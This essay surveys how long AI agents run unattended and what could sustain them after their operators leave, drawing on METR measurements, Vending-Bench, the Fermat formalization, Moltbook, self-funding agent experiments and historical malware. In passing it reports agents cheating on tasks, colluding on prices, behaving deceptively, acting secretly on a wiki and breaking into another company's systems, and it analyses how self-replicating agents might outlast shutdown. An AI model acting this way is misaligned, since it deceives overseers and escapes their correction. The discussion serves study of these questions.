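*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on tasks where no program could check the answer. METR asked them to design new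 evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore get from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though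 each is a tenfold increase.

How cheating is counted makes a bigger difference than either. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June, was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR considered neither figure robust. Cheating matters particularly when an agent runs unattended, because it makes the job look finished, without the failed test that would otherwise reveal the problem.

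The horizons also may not carry over well to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths estimated on METR's scale with those OpenAI and Google observed in studies of their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. These results are consistent with METR's warning that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, unlike most paid work.

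METR's own testing has the same problem on a smaller scale. A full evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and should take a day. But METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and it also has to check for cheating, so the whole process takes at least a week or two.

### Sessions in everyday use

In recorded use, agents have worked unattended for much shorter stretches. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, published by Anthropic in early 2026, analysed millions of interactions, many of them with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. The paper measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before stopping. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

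Anthropic attributes only part of the rise to better models. The increase was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so users were probably also getting used to leaving the agent alone. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Experienced users also interrupt it more, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, which suggests that they watch for trouble instead of checking every step. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, according to the company, as quoted in The Greek Courier (2026).

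METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In a passage quoted by Ftrain, Anthropic compares this with the longest Claude Code turns, which lasted about 42 minutes, and explains why the two figures don't conflict. METR's figure measures how long a person would take to do the task, while Anthropic's measures how long the machine ran. METR's agents also work without interruption, whereas Claude Code pauses to ask questions and its users interrupt it. A 42-minute turn may have ended because the job was done, so these records show how long people left agents alone but not how long the agents could have continued.

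### A year of running a shop

Running a shop is a better test of endurance than a programming task, because the work never reaches a final answer. The Swedish company Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business. In the first version, every model had some runs that went wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or fell into what the researchers called "meltdown" loops, from which they rarely recovered. According to The Decoder, a breakdown typically began with a false belief about the business, such as thinking an order had arrived when it hadn't. In Flint's terms, one small error was enough to push the process out of its basin. Models that could take in more text at once also broke down.

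Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later, harder version of Vending-Bench. The agent must manage stock, prices, daily fees and negotiations for a full simulated year, and some suppliers try to exploit it. Each run uses many millions of tokens, and a model's score is the average of five runs.

In August 2026 Andon Labs published the results of a contest between three models, each with its own vending machine on the same simulated street. Claude Opus 5 finished the year with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The agents could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

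The best agents can now finish the year with money left, so their problems have changed. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* (2026) lists poor social judgement and deceptive behaviour in newer Claude models, as well as an older problem: performance declines as the record of a long run fills the model's input space. An absent owner would take longer to notice misconduct such as price fixing in a profitable shop than to notice a bankruptcy.

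A simulated year also leaves out the physical work, because a program delivers the goods. When Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a real shop from a small refrigerator in its office, the agent could request labour by email, and people from Andon Labs came in to restock the shelves.

### Eleven days on one theorem

Mathematics suits unattended agents better than running a shop does, because a computer can check every step of a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that took other mathematicians months to verify. The programming language Lean can check a proof automatically, but someone first has to write out every step, including those mathematicians skip as obvious. People expected this to take years for Fermat's Last Theorem.

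Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days. The run began in the early hours of 7 August 2026 and reached the theorem at about 10 p.m. on 17 August. The agents proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code. People wrote none of the mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was a one-line statement of the goal.

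In the first attempts, which failed, the agents made some progress but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic credits the later success to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped to build. Prove2Me keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can look up what still needs proving instead of remembering it. Stored proofs also sped up later work. On the tenth day, an agent finished in two hours and sixteen minutes a step that another had expected to take weeks, mostly because it had already proved the difficult part two days earlier.

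The agents corrected many of their own errors. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before others tried to prove it. On the last morning, a reviewer missed one false lemma, but another agent found a counterexample before any other work relied on the lemma. Among the five things a process may draw on, the project supplied its own standard of success and much of its own repair work, but it ran on somebody else's computers.

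Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who had designed Prove2Me with colleagues at Columbia, occasionally intervened to tell the agents what to do first, with messages such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The agents also followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so people had worked out the argument long before. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

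Anthropic then repeated the exercise without a researcher steering the agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first team. They had more to start from: a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the proof, and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. They did not have Prove2Me, so they coordinated through an ordinary database.

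During this run, the scaffolding sent the lead agent 19 automatic messages, about one every hour and a half, giving the time remaining and encouraging it to keep going. A person wrote the encouragement in advance, and a timer delivered it. The encouragement was therefore part of the starting design, and the agent would have received it even if everyone at Anthropic had left the run unattended.

The other is the hardware. Anthropic had earlier put 100 agents on one shared machine, and more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran short of memory, disk space or processing power. Engineers fixed this by giving each agent its own small virtual computer. It probably also helped that one agent acted as the lead and the other 999 as helpers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they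 can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and replies, and struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported a Google DeepMind figure that seems to point the other way. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This work differs from proving theorems in Lean, which can check whether a proof is correct, because no program can check whether a change to a search engine is one that Google wants.

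The figures were also counted in different ways. Google's 88% includes any change that a human steered, so it would include the 11-day proof, which Peng steered a little. The 28.7-hour run would belong in the remaining 12%. Writing a sentence of direction every day or so takes very little work, but a process that needs this direction still stops, or produces nothing useful, when the person giving it leaves. The second Fermat run is better evidence that some long projects don't need human direction.

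### How much of it is people

When an AI agent posts something at three in the morning, a timer may have triggered it, or its owner may be awake and prompting it. Whether agents were posting without human prompting became a public question in January 2026, when a forum called Moltbook opened for AI agents only. Over 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some seemed to found a religion based on crustaceans, others seemed to declare humanity obsolete, and newspapers around the world reported on it.

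Li used the heartbeat to estimate how much of this came from the agents. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who tells it to post immediately makes them less even. Li measured the unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts by their mean. Intervals of four hours each give zero, while intervals of one, one, one and 13 hours have the same mean but give about 1.3. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

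Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six of the phenomena that had attracted attention, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The security company Wiz had already found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the forum claimed, and 404 Media had found that a person could post directly as any agent.

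The percentages are less precise than they look. Regular intervals between posts show that a timer was running, but not that the agent decided what to write, since an owner can put the message in the agent's instructions. Li found no significant link between the timing of an agent's posts and signs of human influence in their content. Outages also distort the measure. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours during the two weeks Li studied. If that outage counted as an interval, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours would score just over 1.0 and so look human-influenced. Li's broader conclusion, that people were behind most of what made Moltbook famous, doesn't depend much on the exact cut-offs.

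The outage also showed that agents that had run for days without human help could still come to need it. When the forum came back, it had reset every agent's login. A timer could not renew the login, so each owner had to notice the problem and log the agent in again. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents posting had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that the agents whose owners were paying attention returned first. About three-quarters of the agents originally classed as autonomous disappeared from the later observations, though some of their owners may have lost interest.

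### Agents with nothing to do

Moltbook also gives some idea of what agents do when nobody has assigned them a task. An agent with no instructions would do little, because the model would reply to an empty request without calling any tools, which would end the loop. To keep an idle agent going, someone has to give it at least a place to look and a reason to look there. On Moltbook, each agent had a file describing its personality and another suggesting what it might do on the site, and the heartbeat prompted it to act.

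Agents following this routine did not interact much with one another. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second almost never commented on the first agent's posts in return. The rate of such returned comments was 23 times lower than in human social networks. Agents mostly found one another through the feed of new posts and rarely looked for specific agents. Li cites earlier research that found about a third of all messages were copies of a few viral templates.

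Moltbook posts that followed the platform's suggestions got 4.9 times as much engagement as the others. An agent without a task seems to take one from whatever text it is shown, which in this case was a list of ideas and a page of other agents' posts. The same agent might behave quite differently in an empty folder or with access to a bank account.

### Unattended and unnoticed

Nobody directed the 1,000 agents in the second Fermat run, but Anthropic monitored them closely. The agents had no internet access. One program checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a second program separately reviewed each action.

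Agents can also go unnoticed for a time inside a company that is still operating and paying for the computers. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents posted on a largely dormant wiki for roughly two months in 2026, and that independent researchers think OpenAI shut them down after its staff found out.

An agent is unattended if nobody is directing it, and unnoticed if nobody knows enough to stop it. An agent that orders a shop's stock every morning is unattended even if someone reads its reports, but it is unnoticed only if no one does. The length of a run doesn't show whether it is unnoticed, though longer runs are probably more likely to be. Someone who expects to hear nothing from an agent for 11 days has no reason to check on it before then, while someone who expects it to ask for help every ten minutes will soon wonder why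 it has gone quiet.

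## What keeps a program running after its operators leave

A program needs a computer to run on, so when its operator leaves, somebody else has to supply one. Some programs have run on people's computers without the owners' knowledge. Others are stored on a shared network, where strangers pay a fee each time they run one. More recently, researchers and cryptocurrency developers have tried to build AI agents that pay for their own computing.

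### Hosts that don't know

The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Infected machines checked in every day for new instructions. Within months, Microsoft, several security companies and the bodies that manage internet names had formed the Conficker Working Group, which took over most of the places where the machines checked in. The worm's creators got a last major update through in April 2009, according to SecurityWeek. The update sold fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought, and then the instructions stopped. A year later, in *Conficker*, Prince (2010) quoted the security researcher Mikko Hypponen calling it a "headless botnet", meaning a group of infected computers that could be commanded together but that nobody was commanding.

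The Conficker worm kept growing after its operators stopped updating it, because it could spread without instructions. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed more than five years of logs from servers that defenders had set up to receive connections from infected machines. In a typical country, infections peaked around the end of 2010, some 20 months after the last update. The worm seems to have stopped growing only when it ran out of vulnerable computers.

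After the peak, the number of infected machines shrank by a roughly constant percentage each week:

N(t) = H e^(−γt)

Here H is the number of infected machines at the peak, t is the number of weeks since then, and γ is the rate of decline. The median γ across 62 countries was 0.009, which means the number fell by 37% a year, halving every 77 weeks. In the slowest countries it fell by about 23% a year. National campaigns to help owners clean their machines made no visible difference. Infected machines disappeared more slowly than Windows XP computers in general, which suggests that many belonged to people who neither repaired nor replaced them.

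Counts of Conficker infections are rough because the logs record internet addresses rather than machines. A German home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, so one infected PC could appear seven times in a week, while an entire office may share one address. In October 2009, eWeek reported more than 7 million addresses. That December, DiMino (2009) announced new Shadowserver Foundation statistics and described a botnet of 6.5 million. About two years after the outbreak, SecurityWeek reported four million addresses a day, which it took to mean roughly two million PCs. Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million machines still infected after six years. Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* gives more than 600,000 addresses, and Bekker's *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (2019) cites an estimate of up to 500,000 machines.

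The last figure is surprisingly high. A million machines in September 2014, shrinking by 37% a year, would have left about 100,000 by July 2019. The estimates may have counted different things. The clean-up may also have slowed, since careful owners would have dealt with their machines first, leaving the ones nobody looked after.

The PlugX worm also lost its operators, but someone else could still take control of it. It spreads through USB drives, and the U.S. government attributes it to hackers working for China. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 for an abandoned internet address that one version of the worm still contacted. According to The Record, between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses contacted it every day, and more than 2.5 million did so within six months. SecurityWeek reports that anyone who took over that address could send commands to the infected machines.

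Sekoia proposed two ways to clean the machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. One made the worm delete itself, and the other also cleaned any USB drive plugged into the computer. The company let each country's authorities decide whether to act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the FBI tested the deletion commands for side effects and then obtained nine warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, whose owners had typically not known about the infection.

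According to Schneier (2025), in *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*, at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. Changing addresses probably account for much of the gap, but some infected computers may have been off, and no command can reach an unplugged USB drive. Like Lenski's frozen bacteria, a copy on such a drive does nothing until somebody returns it to the right conditions.

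### Programs that wait for a caller

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep in identical copies, and a smart contract is a program stored in that record. On Ethereum, the best-known network for smart contracts, anyone can run a contract by sending it a message and paying a fee. The network rewards the people whose computers do the work. All of this continues even if the contract's author dies or changes her mind, and she can't withdraw the contract unless she included a way to do so in the code.

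But a contract, like a stored AI model, does nothing until something calls it, and each call costs money. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that, without money of their own, AI agents that use blockchains also "remain dependent on human sponsors". A contract that people stop using can stay available for years without running.

In 2022 a group of artificial-life researchers tried to make a smart contract that would support and copy itself. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes their aim as an artificial agent that lives for itself and is not a tool for people. The contract worked on Rinkeby, a test network that Ethereum's developers provided and have since retired. Rinkeby's currency had no market value. A contract stops running when its network shuts down, even if its author cannot remove it.

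The most famous attempt to stop a contract came in 2016. That spring, investors put about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into The DAO, an investment fund that existed only as a contract. The ether was worth around $150 million, according to a 2017 report by the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. On 17 June an attacker used a flaw in the code to move 3.6 million ether, almost a third of the total, into a separate fund. The DAO's programmers could see this happening but had no switch to stop it, though the contract's rules prevented the attacker from spending the money for several weeks.

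The remedy was to change Ethereum itself. On 20 July, most of the people running the network's computers adopted new software that moved the ether into a contract where investors could claim refunds. A minority objected that nobody should rewrite the record and continued with the old software. Their network, Ethereum Classic, still exists, and the attacker kept the ether there.

The DAO could run without its authors, but it needed thousands of computer operators, who could stop it if enough of them agreed. Operators don't always agree, though. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a contract that many digital wallets relied on, freezing more than 500,000 ether, and proposals for another rescue failed. Courts have since considered whether an unchangeable contract has an owner.

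### The break-even condition

An agent that paid its own bills wouldn't need unwitting hosts or paying strangers to start each run. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the condition for this. Over some period, such as a week, the agent's expected income must at least equal its running costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(server) + C(fees) + C(retries)

- E[R] is the income the agent can expect, on average, over the period.
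- C(model) is the cost of running the language model.
- C(tools) is the cost of other services the agent uses.
- C(server) is the rent for computing and storage.
- C(fees) is what the agent pays to move its money.
- C(retries) is the cost of failed attempts and of trying again.

Qu and colleagues mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. They also mention that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reports a running cost of about $1 an hour for its M2.5 model. At that rate, a full week would cost about $168, so an agent with the same income would have about $32 left for tools, storage, fees and anything else MiniMax's figure leaves out.

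This is encouraging for anyone who wants such an agent, but the evidence is thin. The $200 figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's maker and the $1 figure from the model's vendor, and the two figures describe different systems. A good week is also weak evidence about the tenth week, when readers may have tired of the posts or the platform may have banned them.

Even an agent that breaks even on average can run out of money. Suppose its balance rises or falls by $100 each week with equal probability. However much it starts with, it will eventually run out with probability 1. If the balance instead rises in 55% of weeks, the average surplus is $10 a week, but an agent starting with $600 still has a (0.45/0.55)⁶, or about 30%, chance of ever running out. Starting with $1,200 reduces the chance to about 9%. Qu and colleagues therefore want such an agent to hold reserves.

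The newsletter Hyperdimensional says that running costs are the only limit intrinsic to AI on how far agents can copy themselves. It predicts that agents will compete for online gig work until the work pays only enough to cover their running costs, and warns that many may turn to crime, which pays better. The prediction about gig work seems right. If one agent can make $32 a week from blog posts, so can its copies, and the price of a blog post will fall, though agents that earn just enough to cover their costs can still keep running.

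A self-funding agent may be easy to stop. Qu and colleagues point out that if it runs on one rented server, the hosting company can switch it off however much money it has. It becomes hard to remove only if it can set up new copies faster than people take them down. At the most advanced stage they consider, the agent also revises its own methods as conditions change, but they assume it keeps the goal its developer gave it, such as making money, so it would not have goal autonomy.

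Hyperdimensional distinguishes "rogue" agents from "sovereign" ones. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were rogue but not sovereign. They ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout and didn't copy their weights elsewhere or try to obtain other computers, so someone could have shut them down.

### Agents that lived on meme coins

The developer Marvin Tong and the Phala Network launched Spore.fun in December 2024 as a public attempt to make agents pay for their own computing. Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months and interviewed its developers for *Spore in the Wild*. Each agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose value rests mainly on jokes and attention, promoted it on the social network X, and used the proceeds to rent computing. The agent ran inside a sealed part of the processor that even the computer's owner could not inspect or alter.

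An agent could reproduce if the total market value of its coin reached $500,000. Software then copied its settings with random changes and started the offspring with their own coins. An agent that missed the target within a set time, such as 14 days, had to destroy itself. The developers chose the standard of success, as a breeder would, but traders decided which agents met it.

The founding agent's line lasted five generations. There were two agents in the second generation, named Adam and Eve, followed by six, four and one in the next three. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants had stopped running and only the founder remained. Its coin was valued at $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000.

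Much of the trouble came from "snipers", traders and automated programs that watched for a new coin and bought up the first supply before anyone else could. They wiped out the earliest launches. The developers hastily wrote a defence, which also annoyed honest buyers, and then a better one that abandoned any launch that looked suspicious. The platform's slogan was "AI must be created only by AI", but without these repairs by its human developers there would probably have been no later generations.

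People also influenced the agents by voting and by talking to them. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) describes votes in which holders of a parent agent's coin chose its offspring's characteristics. Internet trolls found that if they repeated an insult often enough, it entered an agent's stored memory and the agent began repeating it. The agents Adam and Eve started with identical code, but after two weeks of different conversations Adam was posting that it wanted no human-interaction features in its offspring, while Eve welcomed them. Hu and Rong attribute this difference to the text in each agent's memory, not to any intention.

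Humans could stop the agents in Spore.fun, according to Hu and Rong's account, although *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites Spore.fun as a working example of agents with "no human able to reach in and stop them". The sealed processor kept out the owner of the hardware, but the developers had a kill switch that could end any agent. X could also suspend an agent's account, cutting it off from the people who bought its coin.

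The income came from those buyers. An earlier agent, Terminal of Truths, had received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and its meme coin briefly reached a value of $1 billion. Such money comes from patronage and speculation, and it can disappear when people lose interest. Hu and Rong mention a "meme-coin winter", and Qu and colleagues regard reliance on this one source of income as a weakness of nearly all such agents.

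An agent's savings may matter more than its earnings. At $1 an hour, $114,000 would buy about 13 years of computing, if the money kept its value and somebody kept selling the computing. With $219,000 invested at 4% above inflation, the agent could run indefinitely without any other income. A rich enthusiast could leave an agent that much in a will. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) is one of several proposals for dealing with agents whose owners have died.

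### Six agents with $600

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a more recent experiment that gave agents a starting balance and let them look for work. It covers six agents over about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. The agents used several language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model call reduced the agent's balance, and an agent whose balance ran out would count as dead.

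None of the agents earned enough to keep running after its initial $600 ran out, so from 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. Around the 85th day, a stranger paid $5, equal to eight hours of the allowance, for a collection of essays that an agent called sami had written and published. This was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own.

The researchers had set sami's timer to five minutes, so it woke dozens of times a night, read its notes to find out who it was, and went back to sleep. At a few cents each, these wakings wasted most of the day's budget. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

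People also helped in less visible ways, by creating the agents' accounts, repairing failures, and making software changes the agents requested. Much of this was unavoidable, because websites ask for phone numbers and use tests designed to keep machines out. An agent may be able to do a job but not to open the account a customer would pay through.

Masumori and colleagues blame the websites only in part. They found that a model that competently solves the problems it is given is much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. The agents wrote essays, composed over a thousand pieces of music and built games, but hardly anybody paid for them.

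The experiment also shows little about whether language models want to survive. The researchers removed the software's standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life. Activity not prompted by a message then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate behaviour that emerged on its own from behaviour they had suggested.

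### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Models have improved since these trials, and the Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how much. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as animation, game development and architectural design, that clients had paid people to do. Judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

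This greatly lowers the price at which an agent breaks even. Suppose an attempt at a project costs c, and clients pay only for acceptable work. If a fraction q of attempts succeed, the agent covers its costs when the price is at least c/q. That minimum is 40 times the cost of an attempt at a 2.5% success rate, but only about 2.4 times at 41.3%. Many freelance projects pay hundreds of dollars, so at least some should now be profitable, unless attempts are very expensive.

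However, the index doesn't measure profit. Its agents don't have to find clients, win their trust, open an account or collect the money, which is where OpenLife's agents failed. A freelancer who failed on nearly three projects in five would also soon run short of clients. Qu and colleagues cited the 2.5% as evidence that self-funding agents were still some way off. That figure is now out of date, but their complaint that no benchmark measures income and running costs together still holds.

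An agent that used Claude Fable 5.2 would also depend on Anthropic, which could refuse to serve it. The agent could avoid this by running a model whose weights anyone can download, but it would still have to rent a computer from somebody.

### Power, chips and hands

In all of these cases, people kept the computers powered and repaired, whether or not they knew what was running on them. A self-funding agent can pay for this work like any other customer. It can even hire people for physical jobs through RentaHuman, a website that Qu and colleagues mention. But its money is useful only while people are willing to sell, so an agent can be independent of its operator and every other particular person and still depend completely on people in general.

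If everybody stopped work, the electricity would probably fail first. Gordon Masterton, then president of Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, told *New Scientist* in 2006 that blackouts would begin within 24 to 48 hours, as power stations ran out of fuel. Wind turbines and solar panels would still supply some power, but the grid would fail within weeks or months without maintenance. Large data centres have backup diesel generators, typically with fuel for a day or a few days.

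Without people to repair or replace failed machines, a program's supply of working hardware would gradually shrink. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of a training run on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Software dealt with nearly all of them, and people had to make a significant intervention only three times. The software could restart the run because working hardware was available to replace whatever had failed.

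About 220 of those interruptions came from faults in the chips or their memory. If each fault had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% of the chips would have been lost each year, and half would still have been working after seven years. This estimate is rough because many faults clear when the machine restarts, and old chips may fail more often than new ones. A data centre would stop long before then, because pumps and fans wear out and chips have to shut down within minutes if their cooling fails.

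A small system might run much longer. NASA's Opportunity rover worked on Mars from 2004 until 2018 on solar power, with nobody there to repair it, and stopped only when a dust storm blocked the light. Engineers on Earth sent it commands, but a small language model on a solar-powered computer wouldn't need them. In a dry, cool room, it could plausibly run for years after everyone had gone. On these figures, most of the AI that people now use would last for days, while an isolated machine might last for a decade.

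### Machines that build their own parts

To last longer than its components, an AI system would have to replace them. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. His machine has a constructor, which can build any machine given the parts and a written description, and a copier, which duplicates descriptions. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the copied description into the new machine.

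If the description covers the constructor, copier and controller together, the machine builds a second set of all three and gives it a copy of the description, so the new machine can do the same. Von Neumann had the machine use the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as text to copy. Otherwise the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

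An AI agent that copies its files to a rented server does only the work of the copier in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. Other people's factories have already done the constructor's work of building the hardware. Von Neumann also simplified the problem by letting his machine work in a store of ready-made parts, so his design doesn't explain where the parts come from, and getting them is most of the difficulty for AI.

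In a 1980 study, a NASA team designed a factory for the Moon that would dig up lunar soil and use it to build another factory. The team estimated that the factory could make roughly 90% to 96% of what it needed. The rest would come from Earth, including microelectronics, which are hard to make but light enough to send by rocket. This was a sensible compromise for a lunar factory, but microelectronics are what an AI system most needs to replace. The factory would also fail the test of closure that Montévil and Mossio apply to organisms, because it would depend on chip plants on Earth.

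Making the most advanced chips requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Each machine has about 100,000 parts from a large network of suppliers. To be fully self-sufficient, AI systems would need robots that could run mines, refineries, power stations and chip plants, and also build more robots. They could make this easier by accepting slower chips with older designs, and the existing stock of chips would give them some time. If 9% of chips were lost each year, keeping a million running would take about 90,000 new ones annually.

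AI systems might come to depend much less on people before they could do all of this. Robots that could only swap failed chips for spares and refuel the generators would keep a data centre running for as long as the spares and fuel lasted, instead of for days. In Lo and Zhao's model, even a partial ability to recover without people can stop selection from favouring helpful AI.

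## What happens to the designer's intent

A machine that could replace all its own parts might keep running for centuries after its designers died, but it would not necessarily keep doing what they wanted. Philosophers argued about a related matter long before computers existed, using the solar system as their example.

### God's watch

Isaac Newton noticed that planets and comets slightly disturb one another's orbits. He thought these disturbances would probably build up until the solar system needed God to put it in order again. In November 1715 the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz complained in *Mr. Leibnitz's First Paper* that this made God a poor watchmaker, who had to wind his watch from time to time, clean it and even mend it. Leibniz argued that the more often a workman has to mend his work, the less skilful he must be.

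In *Dr. Clarke's First Reply*, the clergyman Samuel Clarke defended Newton by denying that God is like a watchmaker. A watch can go on without its maker because he only arranges weights and springs, whose forces he didn't make. Clarke argued that God made the forces too and continually preserves them, so nothing happens without his government. He added that a king whose kingdom ran perfectly well without him would be king in name only, and he suspected that people who said a kingdom could run this way would be glad to get rid of its king.

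In *Mr. Leibnitz's Second Paper*, Leibniz replied that he had never said the world could run without God, who preserves it at every moment. He held that it runs without repairs because God foresaw every fault and provided the remedy beforehand. He compared God to a king who has educated his subjects so well that he never needs to correct them, but who is still their king.

Leibniz and Clarke therefore agreed that God continually sustains the world, but disagreed about whether it needs repairs. They also disagreed about what it takes for a maker to be in charge. Leibniz thought it was enough for everything to go as the maker planned, while Clarke thought the maker must still be governing, so a machine that runs alone can meet Leibniz's standard without meeting Clarke's.

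This makes little practical difference if the maker is God, who in Leibniz's view never changes his mind, but human designers often change theirs. If a king trained his subjects perfectly and later wanted something else, they would keep doing what he used to want.

In *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley argues that anyone who finds a watch on a heath will conclude that somebody designed it. He then supposes that the watch contains machinery for making another watch like itself, and thinks the finder would admire the designer all the more. The first watch would have made the second only in the sense that a stream grinds corn, since the stream drives the mill but did not build it. Paley argues that a longer line of watches would still need a designer, just as a chain needs something to hang from however many links it has.

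Paley's watches copy themselves faithfully. If each instead differed slightly from its parent, watches that made more watches could become more common. After many generations they might not tell the time at all, because telling the time doesn't help a watch make watches. Somebody would still have designed the first watch, but this would explain less and less about the later ones. For example, Thomas Ray wrote Tierra's first program, but he didn't write or plan the parasites that descended from it.

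### Purposes put into machines

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned in a 1949 piece quoted by Vice that the more independence people give a machine, the more room it has to go against their wishes. He gave his reasons in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he argued against the common belief that people can change what a machine does at any time because they made it.

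One of Wiener's examples was a program for playing draughts. It scored positions by adding up factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. From time to time it reviewed past games to see which weighting of those factors was associated with winning, then played with the new weighting. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat its programmer.

Wiener's main worry was that people would step in too late. A driver who sees a wall can stop the car in principle, but the car may hit the wall before he reacts. A factory owner who programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener compared such an owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because he can't feel where his legs are. People overseeing a machine need information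 about what it is doing as well as a way to stop it. If they can't step in quickly enough, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that they have given the machine the purpose they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

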